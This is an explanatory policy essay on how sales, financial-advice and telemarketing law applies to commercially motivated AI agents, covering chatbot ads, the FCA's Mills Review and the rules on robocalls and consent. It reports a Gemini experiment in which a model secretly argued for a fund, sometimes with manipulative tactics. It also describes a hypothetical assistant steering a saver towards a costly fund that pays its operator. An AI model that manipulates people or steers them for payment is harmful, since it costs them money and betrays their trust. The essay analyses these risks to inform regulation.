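# What sales and financial-advice regulation implies for commercially motivated AI agents

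## Why the law restrains paid persuaders, and how AI agents now sell and advise

Sales and financial-advice regulation governs people who earn money by persuading others to buy, invest or borrow, such as telephone sellers, doorstep traders, insurance brokers and investment advisers. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each have their own version, and their legislators wrote most of it with human sellers in mind. Some of this selling and advising is now moving to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that converse with people and may also act for them, for example by placing an order. Many are commercially motivated, meaning the company running them earns more when the customer chooses one option over another.

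One reason to restrain paid persuaders is that they know more than their customers. Someone who sells a fund knows its charges, its commission and the cheaper alternatives, and the customer often knows none of this. In most markets customers learn from experience, since a diner who eats badly does not come back. But a saver who puts a pension into the wrong fund may take twenty years to find out, and may never connect the shortfall with the advice. The way sellers are paid also gives them a reason to exploit that ignorance. An adviser who gains from advice that is worse for the customer has a conflict of interest, and moving a customer towards an option because it pays the seller more is called steering. Sellers also put pressure on customers by picking the moment, keeping the conversation going and making it awkward to say no.

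Paid persuasion is also useful. Sellers tell people about things they want and had not heard of, and commissions have long paid for advice that many savers would not buy for a separate fee. So the law mostly allows persuasion but restrains it in four ways. Contact limits govern when and how a seller may approach someone, for instance by restricting calls to anyone who has asked not to be called. A suitability duty requires advisers to recommend only what fits the customer's needs, means and tolerance for risk, so in practice they must ask about these first. Conflict rules ban some payments to advisers and require advisers to disclose or control others. Cancellation rights let buyers withdraw without giving a reason during a cooling-off period, a fixed time after the sale.

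### Three kinds of agent, by who pays

A merchant's own sales agent has the same job as a shop assistant, and the merchant pays for it. OpenAI began testing a version called "Sponsored Agents" in September 2026. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* explains that a person who clicks an ad in ChatGPT can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, reports that the test involves some US advertisers and that users can ask about a product's specifications and uses before visiting the company's website. OpenAI labels the conversation as advertising and keeps it separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats. A customer who notices the label is in roughly the same position as a customer in a car showroom, who knows that the salesperson works for the seller.

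The commercial motive of a general assistant is harder to see, because people ask it all sorts of questions and most of its answers don't involve a sale. Advertisers may pay the deployer, the company that offers the product to customers, or merchants may pay it a referral fee for each customer the assistant sends. The deployer may or may not also be the developer that trained the model. OpenAI is both. It started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Less than 200 days after launch, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October the ads had reached 89 countries and been used by more than 100,000 advertisers, and that over 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

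OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes how the system works. Adults on the Free and Go plans may see a labelled ad below an answer. Subscribers to more expensive plans do not, and Free users can turn ads off if they accept lower usage limits. The system ranks ads by relevance and advertisers' bids. It uses the current conversation and, if the user has left personalisation on, past chats and stored memories, although personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model interprets what the user wants across several turns of conversation before an auction takes place.

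OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If the company's account is accurate, the conflict of interest lies in the ads shown with an answer, not in the answer itself. Financial firms may advertise if they meet OpenAI's eligibility criteria, and the sensitive topics it names as off limits for ads (personal health, mental health and politics) do not include finance. Under that policy as written, someone who asks about retirement savings could see a fund's ad below the reply. ChatGPT could not comment on the ad unless the user shared it, because the model does not see ads by default.

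Google is also adding ads to its AI products. Its AI Mode, which answers search queries in conversation, already carries ads in the United States, and in late October Google extended them to ten more countries and promised clear labels (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom were due to follow in the fourth quarter (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*). American users now also see ads under follow-up questions. In one conversation on 6 November, ads for phones appeared after one turn and ads for phone cases after a later one. US advertisers cannot opt out (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*). Google's chatbot, Gemini, may get ads next. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, is hiring an engineering director to build them, and the job listing describes using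 context from several messages to match users with ads (Horne, 2026, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*).

An agent that shops or invests for its user is supposed to work for the buyer, and in the clearest case only the buyer pays it. Gemini can already operate food-delivery and ride apps inside a virtual phone. In November Google opened a beta of this to adult owners of certain Pixel and Galaxy phones in the United Kingdom, India and Japan, with the user still confirming the final order (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps*). An investing agent would operate a brokerage account in the same way. But Google is also one of the world's largest sellers of advertising, so Gemini is not purely a buyer's agent, and such mixed roles will probably be common. In ChatGPT a user can already move from a general assistant to a merchant's sales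 agent with one click.

### Whether conversation moves money

Google DeepMind has also published evidence on how far a model can shift people's decisions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The experiments covered public policy, health and finance, and 3,309 people took part in the finance part.

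The researchers told these participants that they were trying out an AI investment platform. Each participant split a hypothetical sum ($1,000 in the American version) between two invented funds. In the British and American versions, one fund tracked the world's 500 largest companies and might gain 8% in a good year or lose 2% in a bad one. The other bought young technology companies and might gain or lose 25% or more. About a third of the participants then read six cards, three praising one fund and three criticising the other. The rest chatted for at least five exchanges with the model, which had hidden instructions to argue for one of the funds. For half of the chatting group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or false urgency. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. Everyone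 then divided the money again.

| Outcome in the financial experiment | One-sided cards | Model given only the goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the larger share to the promoted fund, among people who first leaned the other way | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Moved at least half of the remaining money into the promoted fund, among people who already favoured it or were neutral | 17% | 42% | 49% |
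| Staked some of a real bonus on their final allocation | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Asked to see a professional adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |

Conversation outperformed the cards on every row except the last, where the differences could be due to chance. The cards were also one-sided, so the gap shows what conversation adds to one-sided written information. Telling the model to manipulate made no significant difference to how many people switched funds, though it did push more of those who already leaned towards the promoted fund further towards it. On these figures, a rule that forbade only lies and scare tactics would have left most of the effect in place. Participants also saw little wrong with the chatbot. People in both chat groups gave it an average of about 3.8 out of 5 when asked whether its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves.

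It is less certain how far this result applies to real selling. The $1,000 was imaginary. The real stake was a bonus of about a dollar, which participants could keep or risk on their chosen allocation, so it measures confidence in a plan more than purchase of the promoted fund. Neither fund was the wrong answer, so the experiment cannot show that anyone ended up worse off. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the chat may simply have led people to engage more deeply with the technical details than the cards did. The result also may not generalise, because in the health experiment the model that had only a goal did no better than cards at changing people's minds. The researchers also gave the model a side to argue, whereas a commercial assistant's bias may come from a payment. A bookshop experiment on sponsored recommendations and tests of 23 models with sponsored products are closer to that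 situation.

### What changes when the seller is software

The most obvious difference between human sellers and AI agents is cost. Firms pay human sellers for their time, so they save persistence for customers who look worth the expense. An extra conversation with an AI agent costs so little that a company can afford to pursue even a small sale patiently or return to it many times.

A human seller also has to work out who the customer is, often within a few minutes. An assistant may have months of conversation in memory, including money worries the user mentioned while asking about something else. Akbulut and colleagues cite conflicting results on whether tailoring a message makes it more persuasive. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile persuaded significantly better, while Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects in 2025. OpenAI's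 advertising system uses information about a user to choose which ad to show, and the company is also introducing a feature that adjusts an ad's wording to the conversation, as 최 reports.

AI agents also behave more uniformly than human brokers. A dishonest broker harms only their own clients, and their colleagues may be honest. One line in a deployer's instructions can bias millions of conversations at once, and correcting that line can remove the bias. The wording still varies between conversations, and the same behaviour can affect people differently. In the financial experiment, the results for India differed markedly from those for Britain and America. Even so, testing a sample of conversations reveals more about an AI agent than testing a few brokers would reveal about their brokerage.

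Regulators have long relied on the threat of barring advisers from the industry and ending their careers. Software has no licence or livelihood to lose, so any penalty has to fall on the deployer or the developer.

AI agents are in one respect easier to police than human sellers and advisers, because a chat is a written record, while a face-to-face conversation leaves little trace unless somebody records it. But the chat record lasts only as long as the company keeps it, and few outsiders see it. When a ChatGPT user deletes their ads data, OpenAI removes it from its servers within about 30 days, and advertisers receive only aggregate figures such as total views and clicks.

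### The $40,000 question

The rules have to deal with cases like this hypothetical one. A 58-year-old asks an assistant where to put $40,000. Fund A charges 1.5% a year and pays the assistant's operator (its deployer), while Fund B charges 0.2% and pays the operator nothing.

In the first year fund A costs about $600 and fund B about $80. If both earn 5% a year before charges and the saver leaves the money alone until age 67, fund B grows to roughly $61,000 and fund A to roughly $54,500. The saver who took fund A is about $6,500 poorer and will probably never see that figure, since no statement shows what the other fund would have earned.

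The assistant could do this without saying anything false. It could name fund A first, describe its managers and record at length, and mention the charge only in the last line. It would not need to pressure the saver, who came to it for advice. As OpenAI describes ChatGPT, fund A could buy space below the answer but not a place in the answer itself. In the $40,000 case, by contrast, the operator earns money from the recommendation, and a saver reading the reply would have trouble telling the two arrangements apart.

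## Deciding whether an AI agent counts as a regulated seller or adviser

Many duties in financial law bind only firms inside the regulatory perimeter, the line between activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation and those that do not. The Financial Ombudsman Service can order compensation for a British saver who got unsuitable advice from an authorised firm, but it usually cannot take a complaint about a company outside the perimeter. So in the $40,000 case, a regulator has to ask whether the assistant's operator was giving regulated advice before asking whether fund A suited the saver.

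Most cases can be decided by asking whether the agent's reply recommends something, whether the recommendation is personal, whether it concerns a regulated product, whether anyone is paying, and whether the agent also arranges or carries out the deal. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all use versions of these tests, but they set different boundaries between regulated and unregulated activity.

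### Recommendations and personal advice

American law has separate tests for brokers, who carry out trades for customers, and for investment advisers. A broker's duties to a retail customer begin when the broker makes a "recommendation". To decide whether a message is a recommendation, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, consider whether a customer could reasonably take it as a call to action and whether it would reasonably influence the customer to trade a particular security. The more closely a message is tailored to the individual, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation.

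FINRA's predecessor applied this test to websites in 2001. It said that a search tool that let customers filter a wide range of securities by objective criteria generally did not make recommendations, but that a tool did make them if it asked for a customer's age, finances and risk tolerance and then displayed specific securities to buy. An assistant that answers the saver's question with the name of a fund is much closer to the second tool.

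An AI agent can meet the test for an adviser without making a call to action. According to Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a law firm's guide, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as someone who is in the business of providing advice, recommendations, reports or analyses on securities and does so for compensation. The guide concludes that an AI tool that generates investment advice could trigger the duty to register. Robo-advisers, online services that build a portfolio from a questionnaire, already register.

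Read literally, that definition would cover a financial newspaper, so Congress excluded the publishers of genuine publications with a general and regular circulation. The Supreme Court explained the limits of this exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked the adviser registration of Christopher Lowe's company after he was convicted of offenses that included misappropriating a client's money. Lowe sold investment newsletters after the revocation, and the SEC tried to stop them and lost. The Court held that Congress had meant to regulate personal advice, and that Lowe's newsletters fell within the exclusion as long as his dealings with subscribers remained "entirely impersonal". Three other justices thought that Lowe was an adviser under the Act but that the First Amendment protected his newsletters.

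The chatbot's reply to the saver looks more like the person-to-person relationship that the Court left subject to the Act than like a publication. The chatbot produces it only because one person asked a question, and it may draw on that person's age, savings and retirement date. The chatbot company could argue that it resembles a publisher because it offers one service to everybody, and it would certainly raise the free-speech point. Money from fund A would weaken the company's case further, because the Court took a genuine publication to mean one that offers disinterested commentary, as opposed to promotion by a "tout".

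EU law defines investment advice as a "personal recommendation" about a transaction in a financial instrument. The adviser must recommend a specific step, such as buying, selling or holding a particular instrument, and must either present it as suitable for the person or base it on that person's circumstances. A recommendation issued exclusively to the public does not count, but one sent to an individual over the internet can. A chatbot that adds "this may not be suitable for you" avoids presenting its recommendation as suitable, but the recommendation may still count as advice if the chatbot based it on what the user said about their age and retirement.

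In the United Kingdom, the usual distinction is between advice and guidance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes regulated advice as a personal recommendation based on individual circumstances, and guidance as giving information or narrowing options without making a personal recommendation. Targeted support is a newer category between the two, in which authorised firms make recommendations designed for groups of consumers with common characteristics.

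That description fits most authorised firms, but the legislation has a wider test for companies without authorisation, such as technology companies that have never applied for it. Since January 2018, most authorised firms have given regulated investment advice only when they make a personal recommendation. An unauthorised company gives regulated advice whenever it advises investors on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, whether or not the advice is personal. The legislation excludes periodicals and regularly updated news services, roughly as American law does, but only if their principal purpose is neither to give investment advice nor to lead people to buy or sell investments.

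### Products, payment and execution

The product question is usually easy for a fund, which counts as a regulated investment in all three jurisdictions. Advice to leave the money in an ordinary savings account generally falls outside the investment-advice rules. Mortgages, insurance and debt have their own tests, and Mills notes that the problem of distinguishing advice from guidance recurs across much of retail finance.

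A generic reply can also fall outside the EU and UK definitions of investment advice. Telling the saver to prefer cheap index funds does so because it doesn't identify a particular investment. The US definition is broader, since SEC staff count advice on whether to hold securities at all as advice about securities.

SEC staff explained in 1987 that compensation means any economic benefit, even if it comes from someone other than the client. A referral fee from fund A would therefore count. A monthly subscription that covers recipes and homework as well as investments is harder to classify, though the staff did not require a separate fee for advice. In the UK and the EU, the test is whether the company gives advice as a business. Mills explains the British version, "by way of business", as acting continuously and for commercial purposes. He wants the regulator to examine, among other things,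 how that applies to a general-purpose tool.

An agent that places trades can need authorisation even if it never recommends anything. American law defines a broker as someone in the business of effecting securities transactions for others. According to Debevoise, the developer or operator of a tool that helps people place trades could be a broker, depending on what the tool does. Regulators look for signs such as handling customers' orders or money, or earning a fee for each completed trade. The UK and the EU regulate passing on orders, executing them and managing a portfolio at one's own discretion, each as an activity separate from advice.

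In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a US federal appeals court considered Recurrence, a program that told currency-futures traders when to buy and sell. Its seller told customers to follow the signals without second-guessing them. The court held that the seller had to register as a commodity trading adviser. It also held that the First Amendment did not prevent this, because customers used the program's output as a mechanical trigger, not as information to think about. The case arose under commodities law, so it does not settle what the Investment Advisers Act requires. But it suggests that a free-speech defence weakens as customers use less of their own judgement, which is the direction AI agents are moving in.

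### Five replies to one saver

Suppose the 58-year-old has told the assistant about the $40,000 and about retiring at 67. Fund A pays the operator, which has no authorisation of any kind. The table shows how the tests would probably apply to five possible replies.

| The assistant's reply | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| General explanation: "A 1.5% charge costs you far more over nine years than a 0.2% charge." | Outside the adviser and broker rules | Not investment advice | Guidance |
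| Neutral comparison: "Fund A charges 1.5% and fund B charges 0.2%. Here is what each one holds." | Probably outside, unless the choice of funds amounts to a steer | Not investment advice if it is truly neutral | Guidance if it is truly neutral, but possibly a financial promotion |
| General endorsement: "Fund A is a good fund to buy," in the same words to anyone who asks | Uncertain: depends on the publisher exclusion, which the payment weakens | Not personal, unless the context implies that it suits this saver | Probably regulated, because the operator is unauthorised |
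| Personal recommendation: "At 58, with nine years to go, you should put the $40,000 into fund A." | Investment advice | Investment advice | Regulated advice |
| Purchase: "Given your retirement date, I have bought $40,000 of fund A in your account." | Investment advice, and probably broking as well | Advice or portfolio management, plus handling an order | Advice or management, plus arranging or dealing |

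The general explanation and the personal recommendation are easy to classify. The neutral comparison could still count as advice, because someone has to choose which funds to include. If the assistant compared fund A with a fund charging 2%, it could make fund A look cheap without expressing a preference. SEC staff have said that even a selective list of securities can count as advice. The payment from fund A raises a further problem in the UK, where an unauthorised company may not, in the course of business, invite or induce people to invest unless an authorised firm approves the message or an exemption applies.

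The three jurisdictions differ most clearly on general endorsements, such as "fund A is a good fund." A company operating in all three would have to plan for the British test, which does not require the advice to be personal. Context matters even under the European test, because a reader who has just explained when they plan to retire would naturally take the endorsement as an answer about their own money.

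A human adviser can avoid crossing these lines by following a script. A language model could give all five replies in one conversation, starting with an explanation of charges and recommending fund A three questions later, after the saver has supplied the missing details. A company therefore has to test the product's replies over long conversations, including when users press for a direct answer, because describing the product as educational does not settle whether it is regulated.

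### The British dispute over general-purpose chatbots

The UK has debated this question more openly than most countries. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, holds that general-purpose AI chatbots are unregulated, but that tools set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reported in August 2026 that the FCA had reaffirmed this view.

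Gareth Fatchett, of the law firm FS Legal Solicitors, disagrees with the FCA. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), Fatchett argues that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny", but acknowledges that the legal issues are complicated. To test the FCA's position, Fatchett and colleagues asked several widely available AI models for specific financial advice.

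The wording of the British test lends the challenge some support. The test concerns what a company does, and it does not exempt a company because its product also has uses outside finance. If a chatbot tells an investor that fund A is worth buying, the reply looks like advice on the merits of a particular investment, and the company's position is worse because the FCA has authorised no one to give that advice.

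There are also arguments for the FCA's side. A company that answers questions on every subject may not be carrying on a business of investment advice. The user raises the subject, and the company may have told the model to avoid recommendations. Treating every such answer as regulated could also lead providers to refuse financial questions altogether. According to Mills, only about 9% of British consumers use traditional regulated advice, so many people who lost the chatbot's help would have no adviser.

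These arguments are much weaker where a fund pays for the recommendation. An operator that takes money from fund A has a commercial interest in recommending it, and can hardly claim that investment questions are a by-product of a general service. The FCA's distinction between general and purpose-built tools does not directly address this case, but Mills warns that referral arrangements, paid placement and preferential routing could allow activity much like regulated business to become established outside the regulatory perimeter before oversight adapts.

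Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, led the review at the request of the regulator's board. The review received 140 written submissions, and the FCA published it on 6 July 2026. Mills found the activity-based perimeter "broadly sound" because it covers regulated activities whatever technology a firm uses. But he also reported regulated firms' complaint that AI platforms can offer personal support that the firms cannot. If a bank's app told the saver to buy fund A, the bank would have to show that the fund was suitable. On the FCA's reading, a general chatbot could give the same answer without that duty.

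Mills's first recommendation was that the FCA review general-purpose language models outside the perimeter. Mills suggests in one passage that the FCA conduct this review within three to six months, and in another that it finish within that time, so the latest date would be 6 January 2027. The review would examine how people use chatbots for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. Lawyers would also work out how the rules on advice, financial promotions and arranging apply to a continuous conversation.

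*FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three outcomes that Mills left open: the FCA could amend its guidance, recommend that the government change the regulatory perimeter, or keep its current approach. The FCA cannot change the perimeter itself, because the Treasury defines it. Mills also suggested that the FCA seek stronger powers for the longer term. These include direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act and under the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under regulation without requiring full authorisation.

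Industry reaction was mostly favourable. According to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, Jonathan Herbst of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright said Mills was asking whether the rules should reflect how people now receive financial services, not proposing an immediate crackdown on large technology companies. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, a behavioural finance company, was more doubtful about the technology and said "a plausible-sounding chatbot" for everyone would not close the advice gap.

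The FCA responded in October in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. Rusu said that the FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). She also wanted the companies behind general-purpose chatbots to attach "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to answers on financial matters, but set no deadline. The FCA's answer on the perimeter was to clarify the existing boundary and "not simply to expand our remit", according to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026).

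Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate a change in legislation (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). That makes the second of Mills's three outcomes, a recommendation to the government, look unlikely for now. New FCA guidance could still make a large difference, because the existing test may already cover more than the FCA has been willing to say. Disclaimers would do less, because they could correct a saver's beliefs about protection but would not turn a personal recommendation into guidance.

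In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a statement for companies building AI agents, including technology providers and social media platforms as well as regulated firms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator told these companies to look at what their agents actually do. Calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation. Activities that may require it include financial advice, financial promotions, payment services and credit broking. A product may need authorisation at launch or come to need it as it changes. The FCA also said it would use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary.

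The November statement is hard to reconcile with the earlier view of chatbots. In August the FCA distinguished tools by their purpose, whereas the November list depends on what an agent does. A general-purpose assistant that recommends fund A to a named saver is outside the perimeter on the first approach and quite possibly inside it on the second. The FCA accepts that these questions can be complex, especially where a language model relies on personal context, and it plans a policy sprint on agents with firms, policymakers and technology providers. Albu describes its main concern as agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. A company whose agent does any of these things should expect to need authorisation, but it is still unclear whether a company needs it if its assistant only talks to users.

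### How many people think they are protected

The boundary remains unclear, but many users assume that regulation protects them. On 24 July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 British adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering buying some, according to EconoTimes, and 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated. International Adviser adds that 32% thought they would get compensation from the Financial Ombudsman Service or the Financial Services Compensation Scheme if acting on AI advice went badly, and that 38% were happy to make an investment decision based on AI output alone. These figures describe younger adults interested in investing and may not hold for the saver in the example, who is 58.

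In the same group, 73% accepted that AI can give inaccurate information. People can evidently know that a chatbot may be wrong without knowing whether anyone will compensate them for a mistake.

Yonder Consulting surveyed more than 5,000 British consumers of financial services in April 2026 for the Mills Review (FCA, 2026). When asked about a general-purpose AI tool giving advice about investment options, only 40% correctly said that there was no formal route for recourse. EconoTimes reports this figure as a share of everyone surveyed, while Professional Adviser reports it as a share of people who use AI for advice. The other 60% did not necessarily believe they were protected, since some may not have known.

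### Ordinary goods

If the saver asks the same assistant for a laptop, the five questions mostly do not apply. Governments license some sellers outside finance, such as estate agents in the United States, but nobody needs a licence to recommend a laptop or a pair of shoes. An AI agent that sells such goods is subject only to general law, chiefly the consumer law that applies to every trader. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and states have similar laws. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive selling. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act does the same and lets the Competition and Markets Authority fine companies directly.

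General consumer law helps against an agent that lies about a product or hides important facts, but it does not normally require the seller to find out what the customer needs or to recommend only what suits them. If the operator earns a commission on a $1,200 laptop but not on an adequate $700 model, the agent can praise the expensive one truthfully and at length. Google DeepMind's financial experiment suggested that much of this influence would remain under a ban on deception.

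The agent also needs no authorisation, so no regulator examines it before it starts selling, and none can stop it by withdrawing permission. Authorities mostly learn of problems from complaints, and a customer who has overpaid for a decent laptop may have no reason to complain. Mills notes that consumer law may sometimes provide redress for harm from AI outside the FCA's perimeter. He also cites a 2025 report by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. The report found that the effectiveness of consumer law depends on context and may need further scrutiny.

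The lighter treatment is easier to defend for a laptop than for a pension, because the buyer can judge the laptop within days, can often return it, and has less to lose. But if the agent offers to spread the $1,200 over two years and introduces the buyer to a lender, it may be acting as a credit broker, which is one of the activities on the FCA's November list. A single offer like this could mean that the retailer needs authorisation, even if it intended the agent only to sell laptops.

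## Applying call restrictions to AI voices, messages and chats

A retailer's AI agent may need no authorisation to sell laptops, but it can still break the law by phoning someone who never agreed to be called. Contact rules bind nearly every seller, licensed or not. They depend mostly on who started the conversation and what equipment was used, and hardly at all on whether the product suits the customer. They are therefore easy to apply to an agent that calls people, but do little to restrict one that customers open themselves.

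### The steps of a lawful sales call

Two sets of federal rules overlap in the United States. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) restricts automated calls and lets recipients sue. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the detailed rules under the TCPA. The Telemarketing Sales Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, governs how telephone sellers behave. eCFR's *Telemarketing Sales Rule*, the government's online copy, showed the rule still in force in July 2026.

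A company whose staff sell solar panels by phone must first remove numbers on the national do-not-call registry, which the FTC created in its 2003 amendments to the rule. It may still call a registered number if it has an "established business relationship" with the person. The FTC's *NRRM dba Carshield Attachment to StipulatedOrder* (2024) defines this as a purchase in the previous 540 days or an inquiry in the previous 90. So if someone on the registry types a question to the company's chatbot, the company could plausibly be allowed to make sales calls to them for the next 90 days.

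The company may call only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. in the customer's local time, and it must transmit a caller ID number. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, the caller must promptly identify the seller, say that it is a sales call, and describe the goods. The company must stop calling a customer who asks it to, even if the number is not on the registry.

The TCPA sets stricter limits for machines. It forbids calls to mobile phones that use an autodialler or an "artificial or prerecorded voice", unless the person has given prior express consent or there is an emergency. For sales calls, FCC rules adopted in 2012 require that consent to be in writing. The autodialler limit now covers few systems, because the Supreme Court held in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) that an autodialler must use a random or sequential number generator, and software that calls from a list of known customers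 usually doesn't. Whether these limits apply to an AI agent therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as a "voice".

Some of these limits were designed for sellers with too few human staff. Call centres often dial more numbers than their staff can handle, so the Telemarketing Sales Rule lets sellers abandon at most 3% of answered calls. An AI agent can take every call at once, so the cap would not limit how many calls it makes. Permitted hours and do-not-call lists suit AI agents better, because software can check both before each call more reliably than a tired employee can.

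The registry seems to have reduced calls from companies that obey the law. In a survey taken within a year of its launch, people who had registered reported that their telemarketing calls fell from about 30 a month to 6. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers cited the survey in 2009. Respondents were relying on memory, but the drop they reported is large.

Internet calling then let fraudsters dial for almost nothing, often from abroad, and do-not-call complaints to the FTC reached about 7 million in fiscal year 2017. By 2024 complaints had fallen to about 2 million. Yet YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimated about 53 billion robocalls that year, compared with 58.5 billion in 2019. Although its count includes lawful reminders, a fall in complaints seems to be poor evidence of a fall in calls, since people may have stopped answering or reporting them.

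### British and European rules

The main British rules are the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003. A human seller may call anyone unless they have objected or joined the Telephone Preference Service, the British do-not-call list. Automated calls, emails and texts to individuals need consent, although a company may message its own customers about similar products if it gives them an easy way to refuse.

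The regulations define an automated calling system as one that can dial a series of numbers on stored instructions and transmit "sounds which are not live speech". An AI voice agent fits that definition. But the ban applies to "recorded matter", and a defendant could argue that speech a model generates during the call is not recorded. A court would probably resist that argument, because it would leave people less protected from AI agents that can respond to them than from recorded messages.

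Cold calls about pensions have been illegal since January 2019, even when a human makes them. The only exceptions are calls from pension trustees, pension managers or FCA-authorised firms to people who have consented or are existing clients. The government consulted in 2023 on a similar ban for all consumer financial products, but had not legislated by mid-2025. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 raised the maximum fine under the regulations from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

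The European Union's ePrivacy Directive requires prior consent for marketing by automated calling and communication systems "without human intervention". That wording fits an AI voice agent better than the American or British wording does. Member states decide whether calls by human sellers also need consent or whether people only have a right to object. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a regulation that would have replaced the directive, so the 2002 text, as amended in 2009, still applies. The separate Consumer Rights Directive says that a trader who telephones a consumer must disclose its identity and the call's commercial purpose at the start.

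### The FCC's ruling on AI voices

On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled that the TCPA's limits on artificial voices "encompass current AI technologies that generate human voices". Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) explains that telemarketers therefore need prior express written consent before using such a voice, unless an exemption applies. The consent requirement applies even if an employee operates the voice.

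The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (September 2024) proposed going further by defining AI-generated calls and requiring callers to disclose their use of AI, both when asking for consent and during the call. The proposed definition covered only outbound calls. EPIC, a privacy group, asked the FCC to concentrate on interactive AI and cloned voices, noting that many calls with AI voices only give the time of a medical appointment. No final rule appears to have followed.

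Later proposals have mostly favoured callers. People can currently withdraw consent in any reasonable way. The FCC's draft order *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), circulated for its meeting of 30 September, would let callers designate one exclusive method. Businesses had told the FCC that free-form requests often need manual processing. That is a reasonable complaint about an old text-message system, but it is less convincing from a company whose voice agent can hold a sales conversation. An agent that can answer objections about price can also understand a request not to be called again.

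The Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, has also asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial voices in calls to mobile phones without consent. The change would not cover sales calls. The group's president, David McIntosh, argued that political speech deserves the same treatment as calls about deliveries and doctor's appointments, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026) reports that an FCC spokesperson told Reuters there were "zero plans" to act on the petition.

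### What the courts have done to consent

In January 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down an FCC rule that would have tightened consent requirements. The rule was aimed at websites where ticking one box could count as consent to calls from a long list of companies. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Appeals court strikes down FCC telemarketing robocall rule that required specific consent* (2025) explains that consumers would have had to consent to one company at a time, and only to calls on subjects associated with the interaction in which they consented. The court held that the FCC had exceeded its authority. It left the 2012 written-consent requirement in place, but Kelley Drye's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates TCPA 1:1 Consent Rule* notes that the court said three times that the Act requires prior express consent and nothing "plus".

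Five months later, the Supreme Court weakened all of the FCC's interpretations. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, decided 6–3 on 20 June 2025, it held that district courts must interpret a statute for themselves and owe the agency's reading only "appropriate respect" (SCOTUSblog, *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*).

Courts soon weakened the written-consent requirement. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, decided *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control*. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the court found no distinction between written and oral consent in the Act, so either is enough for a prerecorded sales call. A federal court in Maryland has since taken the same view, according to Mintz's *Bradford and Bradley* (2026). AI agents can easily ask for oral consent during a conversation. An agent could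 ask "Shall I call you if the price drops?" near the end of a friendly exchange, and a company could treat a distracted "sure" as permission.

*McLaughlin* also means that judges need not follow the FCC's ruling on AI voices. I do not expect this to matter much, because a synthetic voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word.

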